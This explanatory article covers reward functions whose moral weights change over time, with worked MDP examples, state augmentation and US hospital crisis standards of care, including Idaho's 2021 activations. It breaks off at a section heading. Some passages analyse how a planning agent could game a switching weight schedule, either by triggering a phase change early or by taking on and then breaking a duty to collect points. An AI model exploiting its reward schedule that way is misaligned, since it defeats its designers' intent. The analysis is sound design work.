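# Reward functions whose moral weights change over time

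## How a reward function can hold moral weights that change

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each step an agent takes, so that the agent can compare whole courses of action by adding up the numbers. An agent with several moral objectives, such as safety and freedom, also needs a moral weight for each one, which is a number that multiplies the objective before the addition. These weights can change over time, though textbooks usually keep them fixed. A hospital may rank its aims differently once it is short of ventilators. A government may apply a lower discount rate to the next century than to the next decade, and a person's values may change between the ages of twenty and sixty. Such cases raise the ethical question of whether the standard should change at all, and the technical question of how an agent can plan when it knows that the standard will change. The technical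 question has a fairly complete answer, which comes mostly from the theory of the Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of repeated choice.

### States, actions and totals

In an invented example, a parent decides once each school year whether to walk a child to school or let the child go alone. The example's numbers only illustrate the arithmetic. The *state* is whatever about the present situation matters to the decision, which here is whether the child is practised at the walk. The *actions* are to accompany the child or to let the child go alone. The choice of action affects the chances of each state next year. A child who walks alone will probably become practised, while a child who always has company won't. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state, such as "accompany until practised, then let go". The *reward* is the number assigned to a single step, and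 the agent looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward.

A state is "Markov" if an agent that looks only at that state can choose as well as one that also remembers everything before it (Chen and Allen, 2025, *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*). If some piece of the past still matters, the state must include it.

Many models also include a *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At 0.9, a reward of 10 counts for 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, use $1/(1-\gamma)$ to measure how far ahead rewards still matter, which is about ten steps at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99. A task with a fixed last step does not need discounting, because its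 total reward is finite without it.

### Several objectives, one sum

Suppose the parent cares about safety, $r_1$, and the child's independence, $r_2$. The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum:

$$R_t(s,a) = \sum_i w_i(t)\, r_i(s,a)$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ is the action, $t$ is the step, and $w_i(t)$ is the moral weight of objective $i$ at that step. Only the weights depend on $t$, so changing them affects how much a given walk's safety counts, but not how safe the walk is.

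The rule that fixes the weights for every step is the weight schedule. The simplest kind is piecewise constant, which means that the weights hold still for a while, jump, and hold still again:

$$w_i(t) = w_i^{(k)} \quad \text{for } \tau_k \le t < \tau_{k+1}$$

Each period of constant weights is a *phase*, numbered $k$, and each $\tau$ is a *breakpoint*, where one phase ends and the next begins. For example, the parent might weight safety at 0.8 and independence at 0.2 in the first year, then weight both at 0.5 in the second.

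When the weights are constant, the agent gets the same result whether it weights each step's rewards and then adds them or adds them first and weights the totals. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) uses this fact to turn a problem with many objectives and known weights into an ordinary one with a single reward. When the weights change from step to step, the agent has to weight the rewards before adding them. For example, it has to weight each year's safety by that year's weight, because no single weight applies to the total over both years.

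The weighted sum is itself a moral assumption, and some people reject it. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, point out that if an injury scores −10 and a death −100, ten injuries are as bad as one death, which few people believe. Their model ranks moral theories by priority, with ties allowed, instead of adding them up. In a milder example from Roijers and colleagues, the owner of a mining company may prefer a site with two minerals, to satisfy two sets of clients, even though no set of weights would favor it over richer sites with only one. Changing the weights over time, however often, solves neither problem.

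### What sets off a breakpoint

Time alone can trigger a change in the weights. For example, the parent's weights might shift when the child turns ten, and neither of them can change when that happens.

An event in the world can also trigger the change, such as a near miss with a car or a move to a street without traffic. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a formal way to represent this. A reward machine is a short list of internal states, each with its own reward function, plus rules for which events move the machine from one state to another. In the paper's coffee-delivery example, the agent earns nothing in the first state, even for entering the office. Picking up the coffee moves the machine to the second state, where delivering it to the office earns a reward.

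The trigger may also be a series of past events, such as twenty solo walks without trouble. No single walk is enough, so the parent has to keep count. A reward machine can't keep an unlimited count because it has only finitely many internal states. As Toro Icarte and colleagues note, it can't express a reward that depends on how many times the agent has visited a place. It can count up to a fixed limit, though, and counting twenty walks takes twenty-one states, including one for zero.

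The choice of trigger affects the agent's incentives. The agent can't change when it reaches a given age, but it may be able to cause or prevent an event, and its own conduct makes up much of any record used as a trigger. If it expects to score better under the next phase's weights, it has a motive to trigger the change early.

### Which time?

"The weights change after a hundred" is ambiguous because it could refer to at least three things: steps within the task, calendar time or a person's age, or progress in training. Each step is a decision, whereas time and age advance whether or not anyone decides anything. Progress in training is different from both. If a program learns a policy from ten thousand simulated school runs and its designers change the weights after run five thousand, the change does not correspond to any child getting older. It influences the final policy, but that policy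 need not contain any change of weights.

Lee, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, show how an agent in a changing environment has to divide limited real time between collecting data and training. In their example, a robot has ten seconds to prepare to reach a box that keeps moving. If it interacts with the world ten times and improves its policy once after each attempt, it gets good data on the box but a poor policy. Interacting four times, with three improvements between attempts, gives it a better policy but makes its predictions of the box's position less accurate. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the environment doesn't change while the agent trains.

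Treating a training run's time limit as part of the task has produced odd behaviour. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper that could see how much time remained. It learned to throw itself forward at the last moment, which they call a "photo finish". That is the right thing to do if the task really ends there, but if the limit was only a convenience of training, the hopper has learned to fall over when it should keep hopping. A different training method, which treats the cut-off as an interruption and estimates the rewards beyond it, produced a hopper that trained in episodes of 200 steps and then kept going for at least a million.

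### Planning backwards

An agent that knows the schedule in advance can plan by backward induction, solving the last step first and using that answer to solve the step before it. The parent's problem is small enough to solve on paper. Suppose each outcome has a safety score and an independence score out of 10, and an unpractised child who walks alone in year 1 has an 80% chance of being practised by year 2.

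| Action and state (safety, independence) | Weighted reward, year 1 (0.8 and 0.2) | Weighted reward, year 2 (0.5 and 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Accompany, either state (10, 0) | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Alone, unpractised (6, 8) | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| Alone, practised (9, 10) | 9.2 | 9.5 |

In year 2, going alone scores higher than company whether or not the child is practised, so that year is worth 9.5 if the child is practised and 7 if not. If the child is unpractised in year 1, company scores 8 that year and leaves the child unpractised, for a total of 8 + 7 = 15. Going alone scores 6.4 in year 1, plus an expected 0.8 × 9.5 + 0.2 × 7 = 9 in year 2, for a total of 15.4. The parent should therefore let the child go alone in year 1, even though company scores higher by that year's weights, because practice will be worth more once the weights have changed.

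A parent who expects the weights to stay at 0.8 and 0.2 makes the opposite choice. For this parent, year 2 is worth 9.2 with a practised child and 8 with an unpractised one, and in year 1 company is worth 16 and going alone is worth 15.36. If the weights then change anyway, the parent sends an unpractised child out in year 2 and ends with 15, which is 0.4 less than if they had foreseen the change.

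The general recipe, which Chen, Chi and colleagues set out for rewards that may differ at every step, sets the value after the last step to zero and works back through

$$Q_t(s,a) = R_t(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s')\big], \qquad V_t(s) = \max_a Q_t(s,a)$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $\mathbb{E}$ the expected value, $Q_t$ the worth of an action and $V_t$ the worth of a state when the agent acts well from then on. Because the calculation judges year 2 by year 2's weights from the outset, the parent who made the plan will still endorse it when year 2 arrives. (Economists call this dynamic consistency, and some ways of discounting the future lack it.) The result is one policy per step, and Chen and Allen stress that the best action in the same state can differ between steps.

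A moral dilemma that Kolker and colleagues analyse shows the effect of the clock without any change of weights. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin, and his next delivery is two hours away. Each hour of waiting kills him with probability 0.6. Taking his neighbour Carla's insulin risks both their lives, and if each death scores −10 it has an expected score of −5. With one hour to go, waiting scores −6. With two hours to go, it scores −6 plus a 0.4 chance of facing the second hour's choice, where the better option is worth −5, so −8 in all. Hal is in the same state both times, and waiting is worse the earlier he does it. (These sums cover utility only. Kolker and colleagues also consider theories on which theft is wrong in itself.)

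In a single decision, only the ratio between the weights matters, so doubling them all doesn't change the choice. Across phases, their overall size matters too. If the parent's year 2 weights were 0.25 and 0.25 instead of 0.5 and 0.5, the totals would be 11.5 for company and 10.9 for going alone, and the decision would flip, although safety and independence would still count equally in year 2. Halving all of year 2's weights has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.5, and any factor below 0.8 flips this decision. Roijers and colleagues have the weights sum to 1, which avoids the problem if every phase does the same. If the sums differ between phases, the schedule also sets how much one period matters against another, even if its designer didn't intend that.

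Some agents don't get the schedule of weights beforehand. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2019) studies a simulated mining cart whose objectives are two ores and fuel, with weights that move like market prices. The network takes the current weights as an input and can switch behaviour quickly when they change. But it estimates future rewards as if the current weights would last, much like the parent who didn't expect year 2. That seems reasonable for prices nobody can forecast, but wasteful for a change known in advance, such as a birthday.

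### One unchanging reward on a larger state space

There is a second way to describe all this, in which the reward function never changes. Put the step number into the state. The parent's two states become four: unpractised in year 1, unpractised in year 2, practised in year 1, practised in year 2. On these pairs, define

$$\bar{R}\big((s,t),a\big) = \sum_i w_i(t)\, r_i(s,a)$$

and let every action lead from $(s,t)$ to some $(s',t+1)$. The numbers are the same as before, but $\bar{R}$ is a single fixed function, because the weights now depend on where the agent is in the larger space. This is state augmentation. Pardo and colleagues picture it as a "stack of T time-independent MDPs", with each action carrying the agent down to the next layer. *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation* (2021) uses the same step to apply methods made for unchanging problems to changing ones.

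When an event triggers the change in weights, the state needs a label for the current phase. Toro Icarte and colleagues pair each state of the world with each state of the reward machine, and observe that any policy earns the same expected total reward in the original problem and in the enlarged one. Labeling states by phase adds far fewer states than labeling them by time step. With 1,000 states and 365 daily steps, a copy for each step makes 365,000 states, while a copy for each of two phases makes 2,000. The phase can replace the time step only if the chance of leaving a phase depends only on the current state, phase and action, so if the weights change on a set date, the state must still include the date.

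When a reward depends on what has accumulated so far, the state must include the running total. *Risk-sensitive Semi-Markov Decision Problems with Discounted Cost and General Utilities* (2021) considers an agent whose final score depends on all its accumulated costs, and recovers a standard decision problem by adding the elapsed time and the cost so far to the state. Because a running total may take many values, Roijers and colleagues warn that the enlarged problem may become too big to solve. Even when only clock time would be added to the state, *Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022) notes that it can be simpler to leave the problem unchanged and work backwards.

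Sometimes the state already contains everything the weights depend on, so no extra label is needed. In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to set the weights on energy, achievement and safety from the current state alone, with long-term survival as its goal. In the environments they built, the agent's priorities switched with its situation, and it survived longer than agents using the fixed weightings they tried. The trained rule for setting weights from the state stayed the same even as the weights changed.

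Augmentation requires that the agent can observe the trigger. Pardo and colleagues show this with a problem of two states. The agent starts in A, where at each step it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and it receives −1 at every remaining step there. In a ten-step episode, the best plan is to wait nine steps and jump on the tenth, for a total of 1. An agent that can't observe the time can't tell the tenth step from the first. If it always jumps, its total is −8, so it does best to stay in A and collect 0. Giving the agent the remaining time also made learning better and more stable on standard simulated-robot tasks. Language models have a version of this problem. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) compares agents that learn only their total time budget at the start with agents that also receive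 the remaining seconds at every turn, and the second group did better. A weight schedule based on elapsed time would be of little use to agents that know only their total budget.

Any changing reward function of this form can therefore be rewritten as an equivalent fixed one, provided the trigger is recorded. This equivalence isn't a reason to adopt any particular schedule of weights, because it holds equally for humane, callous and randomly chosen schedules. It also doesn't establish who had the authority to choose the breakpoints.

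## Hospital triage when a shortage becomes a crisis

Hospitals in the United States have a written procedure, called *crisis standards of care*, for changing how they decide whom to treat. In 2009, during the H1N1 influenza pandemic, the federal health department asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the government, how states should prepare for a disaster that left hospitals short of staff, beds or equipment. The Institute of Medicine (2009) defined crisis standards as a substantial change in hospitals' usual operations and in the level of care they can deliver. A disaster must make the change necessary, and a state government must formally declare it. The declaration gives doctors and nurses legal powers and protections that they lack on an ordinary day.

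### Three levels of care

The Institute of Medicine's *Guidance for Establishing Crisis Standards of Care for Use in Disaster Situations* (2009) sorts disaster care into three levels. At the *conventional* level, a hospital uses its normal rooms, staff and supplies. At the *contingency* level, it stretches them, for example by postponing elective surgery or substituting one drug for another, and tries to keep care about as good as usual. At the *crisis* level, it can no longer keep care that good, and some patients face a higher risk of death or harm. A hospital uses up its options at each level before it moves to the next. The levels depend on the hospital, so the same accident may leave a big trauma center at the conventional level and push a small rural hospital into crisis.

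The Minnesota Department of Health's *Ethical Framework for Transitions Between Conventional, Contingency, and Crisis Conditions* (2021) uses two tests to separate contingency from crisis. During contingency, outcomes must stay substantially similar to normal ones, and care must still aim mainly at each patient's well-being and preferences. When care fails these tests, the hospital is in crisis, and its primary aim shifts to the health of the population. A hospital can ration without being in crisis. For instance, it may lower every patient's blood oxygen target to 90% to save oxygen, because nobody expects this to harm patients.

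Behind the shift lie two duties, which the Institute of Medicine's 2009 guidance sets side by side. Clinicians have a duty to care for the patient in front of them, and this is their primary duty. They and their institutions also have a duty to steward scarce resources, which the committee ties to saving as many lives as possible. The two conflict on ordinary days too, but the conflict gets worse as resources run out. The committee found "no uniform answer" about how to weigh them and left the weighing to local working groups. (Surveys could supply weights, as with people's judgments about who should get an organ.)

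For ventilators, though, the committee favored tools that estimate each patient's chance of benefiting. It argued that giving ventilators out by lottery or to whoever comes first would lead to more deaths, because some of the patients on them would die anyway while others who could have survived went without. The usual tool, according to *Simulating crisis triage*, is the SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems from 0 to 24. Most protocols use only the score from the day of triage. Others compare it with an earlier score to see whether the patient is getting better or worse, so an MDP that models those protocols needs to include the earlier score in its state.

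The Institute of Medicine's later toolkit, *Crisis Standards of Care* (2013), uses indicators and triggers to describe how a hospital moves from one level to another. An *indicator* is a measurement or event that predicts a change in demand or resources, such as the number of free intensive-care beds. A *trigger* is a decision point. The "crisis care trigger" is the point where allocation begins to focus on the community rather than the individual, which is almost exactly a breakpoint in a weight schedule.

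A designer of reward functions would want a numerical threshold for when a shortage becomes a crisis, but the guidance mostly doesn't give one. The 2009 committee found no evidence that any particular indicator predicted when to intervene, and no data point that it would trust as an automatic trigger, except in a sudden overwhelming event. At its workshop, some panelists thought that one hospital turning ambulances away should count as an indicator, while others said that several hospitals in their areas did this routinely. They did agree that it was an indicator when 18 Chicago hospitals turned ambulances away during a severe heat wave. Romney, Fox and colleagues (2020), in *Allocation of Scarce Resources in a Pandemic*, reviewed 31 state plans and found clear indicators, triggers and lines of responsibility in 16.

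The committee was more specific about the conditions for formal triage. The hospital must have identified the resource that is running out, used all its surge capacity, and conserved and substituted wherever it could. It must have asked local and regional officials for help, and found that transferring patients or bringing in supplies is impossible or would come too late. A state of emergency must be in force or about to be declared.

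### Idaho, September 2021

Idaho first activated crisis standards of care at the request of Kootenai Health, a hospital in Coeur d'Alene. According to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *Idaho activates Crisis Standards of Care in North Idaho*, the hospital asked for them because COVID-19 patients had overwhelmed its region. An advisory committee met online on September 6, found that staff shortages had severely affected normal care and that hospitals had exhausted every contingency measure, and recommended activation in two northern health districts. The department's director, Dave Jeppesen, activated the standards the same day. Boone (2021) reported in *Stretched to the limits, Idaho health experts enact ‘crisis care standards’* that the department did this quietly on the Monday and told the public on Tuesday morning.

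Ten days later, on September 16, Jeppesen extended the standards to the whole state. St. Luke's Health System had requested them, and the committee had met the day before. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare warned patients that they might have to wait for a bed, be placed in a converted conference room, or move to another hospital, possibly in another state. An otherwise healthy person who would recover quickly might get a ventilator before someone unlikely to recover. The declaration allowed these changes but didn't require them, so hospitals applied the standards as needed under their own policies, and those that were coping could continue as before.

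Idaho took longer to leave crisis standards than to enter them. According to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *Idaho deactivates crisis standards of care except for north Idaho*, individual health systems first reported that they had returned to contingency operations. The committee reviewed the situation on November 19, and on November 22 Jeppesen ended crisis standards everywhere except the Panhandle, in the far north.

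Two months later, part of the state returned to crisis standards. This time the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *Idaho activates crisis standards of care in three health districts* cites shortages of staff and blood. OPB's *Crisis standards activated for southern Idaho health systems* (2022) reports that the committee had recommended statewide activation, but Jeppesen limited it to the south.

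None of these announcements gives a numerical threshold, and people working in the same hospitals disagreed about whether they had reached a crisis. One Idaho clinician in *Experiences of US Clinicians Contending With Health Care Resource Scarcity* recalled that all the intensive-care doctors thought a statewide declaration was probably right, while administrators thought their institutions weren't in crisis. A Minnesota clinician complained that almost nobody had been in an official crisis, although staff had been in a real one. ASPR TRACIE, a federal information service on health emergencies, found that neighboring states sometimes took very different approaches, which created risks for patients and possible legal liability for hospitals. *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19*, a National Academy of Medicine paper, adds that in several critical instances people ignored or subverted plans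 that might have helped.

States have revised their frameworks piecemeal. Minnesota updated its framework in November 2021 to clarify what counts as a fair process when decisions have to be quick. Arizona revised its plan after disability and aging groups filed a complaint, which the federal Office for Civil Rights resolved. McKnight's, a trade publication on long-term care, reports that the Arizona plan now calls for "all efforts" to find out a patient's goals and treatment preferences before and during crisis care. In August 2026, the National Academies' *Opportunities for Strengthening and Updating Crisis Standards of Care Frameworks* announced a new expert review of how the standards had worked in practice. The concerns listed in the National Academies' *Opportunities for Strengthening and Updating Crisis Standards of Care* (2026) include pressure on staff and supply chains and the lessons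 of COVID-19.

### One ventilator, two patients

A constructed example shows what can go wrong if a planner treats the shift from one duty to the other as a literal change of moral weights on a known date. A hospital has one ventilator. Patient A arrives on day 1, and the ventilator would raise A's chance of survival by 0.3. Patient B arrives on day 2 and would gain 0.8. Whichever patient gets the ventilator keeps it, so the hospital can treat only one. Treating either patient earns 1 point for duty to the patient, and the model multiplies each patient's points by the weights in force on the day treatment starts.

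| Weights (duty, survival) | Treat A | Wait for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 on both days | 0.86 | 0.96 | B |
| 0.2 and 0.8 on both days | 0.44 | 0.84 | B |
| 0.8 and 0.2 on day 1, then 0.2 and 0.8 on day 2 | 0.86 | 0.84 | A |

Under either fixed weighting, the agent waits for B, because treating B scores as well as treating A on duty and better on survival. But when the weights switch at the start of day 2, the agent treats A. The switch was meant to make survival count for more, but it led the agent to choose the patient with less to gain.

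This happens because a duty point is worth 0.8 on day 1 and only 0.2 on day 2, so the agent tries to collect one before its value drops. If the breakpoint moves to day 1, the crisis weights apply to both patients and B scores higher, 0.84 to 0.44. If it moves to day 3, the ordinary weights apply to both and B again scores higher, 0.96 to 0.86. A one-day difference is plausible, since in Idaho's statewide activation the committee met one day and the director decided the next.

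Foresight lowers the survival gain here. An agent that doesn't know about the switch expects 0.96 from waiting, so it holds the ventilator, and B gets it on day 2 for a score of 0.84. That score is 0.02 lower than that of the agent that saw the change coming, but the survival gain is 0.8 instead of 0.3. Anticipating the new weights helped the parent deciding about the walk to school, but it helps the hospital only if the schedule is a good measure of what matters across both days.

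The example assumes that B is certain to arrive. If B arrives with probability $p$ and the ventilator otherwise goes unused, an agent with fixed weights of 0.8 and 0.2 should wait only if $p$ is above about 90%. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the threshold is about 52%. Under the switching schedule, the agent never waits, even if B is certain to arrive.

### The scale of each phase

Both pairs of weights in the example sum to 1, but that precaution isn't enough. Multiplying both day-2 weights by anything above about 1.024 makes B the choice again, because 0.84 × 1.024 is just over 0.86. Scaling the day-2 weights up by about 2.4% therefore changes which patient gets the ventilator, even though the ratio of duty to survival stays the same.

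There are other natural ways to set that scale. In every row below, survival counts four times as much as duty on day 2, and A scores 0.86.

| What stays constant across the switch | Day-2 weights (duty, survival) | B's score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of the weights | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.84 | A |
| The weight of duty | 0.8 and 3.2 | 3.36 | B |
| The weight of survival | 0.05 and 0.2 | 0.21 | A |

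As with the walk to school, the scale affects only trades between phases, so a designer couldn't learn which scale was right from any number of choices between day-2 patients. In the second row, a crisis makes survival matter sixteen times as much and leaves the weight of duty unchanged. In the third, survival matters as much as before and duty shrinks to a sixteenth. These are different moral positions, and choosing the first row because weights ought to sum to 1 also means taking a moral position.

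The timing of the score is a similar hidden choice. If the model counts A's survival when A recovers on day 2, instead of when treatment starts on day 1, A scores 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 1.04, and B falls further behind.

A defender of the switching schedule can reply that a duty on day 1 isn't interchangeable with a duty on day 2. On day 1 the hospital is working under ordinary standards, A is at the door, and B isn't yet anybody's patient, so sending A away would break an existing obligation. On this view, the two duty points measure different things. B therefore doesn't "do as well on duty", and the agent that treats A hasn't passed over an option that was at least as good in every respect.

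The weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would then record how much each kind of duty is worth. This seems right for ordinary medicine. Under Minnesota's framework, the individual patient's choice and best interests guide conventional care, which leaves little room for keeping a ventilator empty for a stranger. Keeping it empty, as the fixed weights of 0.8 and 0.2 require, seems rather cold by comparison. Still, the defender has to argue that the day-1 duty is worth four times as much, because the ratio of duty to survival within each day doesn't establish that figure.

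The defender also has to explain what happens to the day-1 duty on day 2, because real protocols let hospitals take ventilators away from patients who are already using them. The 2009 guidance describes treatment in a disaster as provisional. Staff tell patients and families in advance that ventilation is a time-limited trial, and a triage team may move the ventilator to another patient if the two patients' prognoses differ clearly and substantially.

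Suppose we extend the constructed example so that the agent can put A on the ventilator on day 1 and move the ventilator to B on day 2. A gains nothing from a single day of treatment, and withdrawing it loses the agent 1 duty point. With fixed weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the total is 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.96 = 0.96, the same as the agent gets by waiting. With the switching weights, it is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.84 = 1.44, far better than any alternative. The agent would gain 0.6 even if B didn't exist, because it takes on an obligation when duty has a high weight and breaks it after the weight has dropped.

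One repair is to penalize a broken duty at the weight that applied when the duty began. The total falls to 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.84 = 0.84, and the agent keeps A on the ventilator. The state must then record when each patient was admitted. This repair fits the defender's claim that day-1 duties are a separate kind of duty, and some real policies include a similar rule. The 2009 guidance compares rules for people who already depended on ventilators before a disaster. A New York task force exempted those in long-term care facilities from triage, partly because taking their ventilators would force clinicians into an unacceptable reversal of their caring role. The World Health Organization included them, reasoning that everyone must share the sacrifice equally. The Veterans Health Administration considered either position ethically defensible and chose the exemption.

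### Setting the switch

A designer who still wants the weights to change has some practical choices to make.

A date or an event can trigger a change in moral weights. Shortages don't follow a calendar, so the American guidance relies on events. The 2013 toolkit calls an indicator "actionable" if an organization can affect it. For example, a hospital that is running out of staffed beds can call in more staff and so postpone its own crisis. The committee wants hospitals to do this, but power over a trigger also gives an agent a motive to cause or block a change in weights for worse reasons.

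For simple emergencies the toolkit recommends scripted triggers, such as activating an ambulance service's disaster plan when an accident has more than ten victims. These triggers are quick, and the committee would rather they send too much help than too little. The committee doesn't want a script for ventilator triage. A database may show no free ventilators because nobody counted the transport ventilators and anesthesia machines. Even when the shortage is real, the hospital should first find out how soon more ventilators could arrive, whether patients could move elsewhere, and whether staff could ventilate some of them by hand. According to the toolkit, the World Health Organization delayed declaring H1N1 a pandemic in 2009 because the disease wasn't severe enough, although the virus met all the established criteria. Triggers that rely on judgment allow this kind of discretion, but the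 toolkit notes that they can also cause confusion. A planning agent also can't anticipate them as easily as it can a date.

In the ventilator example, the planner uses backward induction to foresee the new weights and adjust its decisions to them. The 2009 committee instead wanted hospitals to foresee the shortage and correct it before anyone had to change standards. If the hospital in the example borrows a second ventilator on day 1, it can treat both patients, and the breakpoint hardly matters.

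The weights can change in a sharp step or a gradual ramp. If duty has weight $w$ on day 2 and survival has $1-w$, B scores $w + 0.8(1-w)$, or $0.8 + 0.2w$, which beats A's 0.86 whenever $w$ is above 0.3. A ramp that lowers duty's weight from 0.8 to 0.5 on day 2 and 0.2 on day 3 gives B a score of 0.9, so the agent waits for B. If B doesn't arrive until day 3, the score is 0.84 again and the agent treats A. The ramp reduces the distortion between neighboring days, but the total drop in duty's weight is as large as before.

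Hospital practice combines gradual change with an abrupt step. The three levels form a continuum, but legal protection begins all at once, when a declaration takes effect. *Integrating Primary Health Care into Flexible Surge Capacity* proposes grades of activation, from readiness through partial and full activation to stand-down, but notes that nobody has validated a threshold for them. Minnesota limits the step in another way, by applying crisis rules only to the resource that has run short, so a lack of ventilators doesn't entitle a hospital to ration antibiotics. Changing the weights continuously would create its own problems, because a triage team would apply a slightly different standard every morning and would have to explain to families why a patient lost out on Tuesday when Monday's standard would have favored her.

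A single threshold also tends to make the weights switch back and forth. Suppose, with invented figures, that crisis weights apply whenever intensive-care occupancy is at 95% or more, and that occupancy over a week runs 94, 96, 94, 96, 93, 88 and 84%. The weights change four times in four days. If the hospital enters the crisis phase at 95% but leaves it only below 85%, the weights change twice, on day 2 and on day 7. Engineers call this use of separate thresholds hysteresis, and thermostats use it to avoid switching the heating on and off every minute.

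With two thresholds, occupancy alone no longer determines the weights. At 94% occupancy, the hospital uses ordinary weights on day 1 and crisis weights on day 3, so the state has to include the current phase. The two thresholds make the weights more stable, but they also keep crisis weights in force on days 5 and 6, when occupancy has already fallen to 93% and then 88%. This is in tension with the 2009 committee's principle of proportionality, which requires officials to limit the burdens of disaster policy in time and scale.

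In practice, the level of care can switch back and forth faster than this. The 2013 toolkit describes ambulance services that might work at the crisis level during the day and return to contingency or even conventional care at night. It gives no separate numerical thresholds for entry and exit, but it advises against scripted triggers for standing down, because an apparent return to normal may not last. Idaho's committee was similarly cautious and waited to lift crisis standards until hospitals had reported that they were already back at the contingency level. Crisis standards still returned in January, though partly for a different reason, the blood shortage.

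Someone also has to declare the switch to crisis standards. The 2009 guidance lets a hospital handle a short emergency without state action, such as a bomb blast that puts stable patients on cots for a few hours. For a long or widespread shortage, the committee wants the state to declare crisis standards and issue clinical guidance, so that a patient's chances don't depend on which hospital the ambulance reached. Bedside clinicians see the shortage most directly, but they can't see whether a ventilator is free thirty miles away, and Minnesota tells them not to ration on their own initiative. In Idaho, a hospital asks for the declaration, a committee advises and the director decides, so local knowledge comes in before the official decision. This arrangement also left intensive-care doctors dependent on administrators who didn't share their view of the situation.

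### Scarcity as a price

All of this assumes that the weights change. There is a rival reading, on which the hospital's objective stays the same throughout and only the shortage changes. Economists would describe it with a *shadow price*, which is the amount by which the best achievable total would rise if there were one more unit of a scarce resource. Let $v_i$ be the value of treating patient $i$ under fixed weights, let $x_i$ be 1 if the hospital treats that patient and 0 if not, and let $C$ be the number of ventilators. The hospital's problem is

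$$\max \sum_i v_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i \le C$$

and its solution has a simple form: treat every patient whose $v_i$ is above a price $\lambda$. When there are ventilators to spare, $\lambda$ is zero, and everyone who would benefit gets one. When there aren't, $\lambda$ rises until the number of patients above it matches the number of ventilators.

For the same constructed patients, with weights fixed at 0.8 and 0.2, treating A is worth 0.86 and treating B is worth 0.96. With two ventilators, the hospital treats both and the shadow price of a ventilator is zero. With only one, a second would add 0.86, and any shadow price between 0.86 and 0.96 admits B and excludes A. An onlooker who saw the hospital treat someone like A in a quiet week and refuse A in a crowded one might wrongly conclude that its values had changed.

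The fixed objective also explains why triage seems to be based only on survival, not duty. The hospital owes each patient the same duty, so the duty terms cancel out when it chooses between two patients, and the choice depends only on the difference in survival. This holds for any fixed weights that give survival some importance. The same ranking exists when there is no shortage, but it has no visible effect because every patient can be treated.

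The Institute of Medicine endorsed something close to this in 2009, when it wrote that "it is the situation that changes during disasters, not ethical standards per se." Its *Crisis Standards of Care* (2012) can be quoted for either side. It describes ethical obligations as values that do not change even when resources are scarce, but it also finds that disasters can justify "shifting the balance of ethical concerns" towards the needs of the community. Minnesota's framework repeats that last phrase and says that primary goals shift in a crisis, which strongly suggests a change of weights.

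The protocols are easier to classify than the language used to describe them. Minnesota's rule that only the scarce resource may be rationed is what a shadow price would produce, since plentiful antibiotics have a shadow price of zero. A shadow price would also explain why a trauma center and a rural hospital respond differently to the same accident, and why hospitals try to transfer patients, which evens out the shadow price between hospitals. Emergency departments triage patients every day without any declaration. When Idaho activated its standards statewide, hospitals with enough resources were free to ignore them, which would be odd if the declaration had changed the values of every doctor in the state.

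Consent is harder to fit in. Outside a crisis, an order not to resuscitate typically requires the agreement of the patient or a surrogate. The 2009 guidance accepts that in a disaster, protocols may let doctors write such orders when they reallocate a ventilator, and may let them withdraw treatment against a patient's expressed wishes. If consent has a finite weight in a fixed objective, a high enough price can outweigh it. If the ordinary rule is absolute, no price can, and a protocol that sets it aside has changed the rule. Clinicians who find withdrawal far more troubling than never having started seem to treat it as something nearer the second kind. (One prohibition stays absolute in both phases: the guidance doesn't permit anyone to hasten a death intentionally.)

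The two readings also have different implications for design. An agent with a fixed objective values both days on one scale, so it can't produce the reversal in which it treats A, and it gains nothing by taking on duties early and breaking them later. It also has no moral reason to use separate entry and exit thresholds. Only the disruption of switching could justify them, such as the confusion of staff who have to learn a new procedure twice in a week. For ventilator allocation, the price reading explains most of what hospitals do more simply, and an agent that works this way would be safer to build than one whose weights change on a particular date. Its designer would still have to decide separately which ordinary rules a shortage may override.

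The 2009 guidance also recommends an arrangement that neither reading describes very well. It separates the people who make triage decisions from those who give direct care, so that a bedside doctor can keep working for her own patients without having to limit their treatment. Neither her weights nor the triage officer's need to change in a crisis. The hospital's decisions change because the triage officer, rather than the doctor, now assigns the ventilator.

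## Discount rates that fall in steps, and years of life weighted by age

Some weight schedules change simply as time passes, unlike crisis standards, which hospitals adopt when an event forces them to. The British government has long applied a discount rate that falls in steps as a project's benefits get further into the future. The early Global Burden of Disease studies, which measured how much healthy life the world loses to each disease, gave each year of life a weight that depended on the person's age.

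A discount rate expresses the discount factor as an annual percentage. At a rate $r$, a benefit $t$ years away counts for $1/(1+r)^t$ as much as the same benefit today.

### The Green Book's steps

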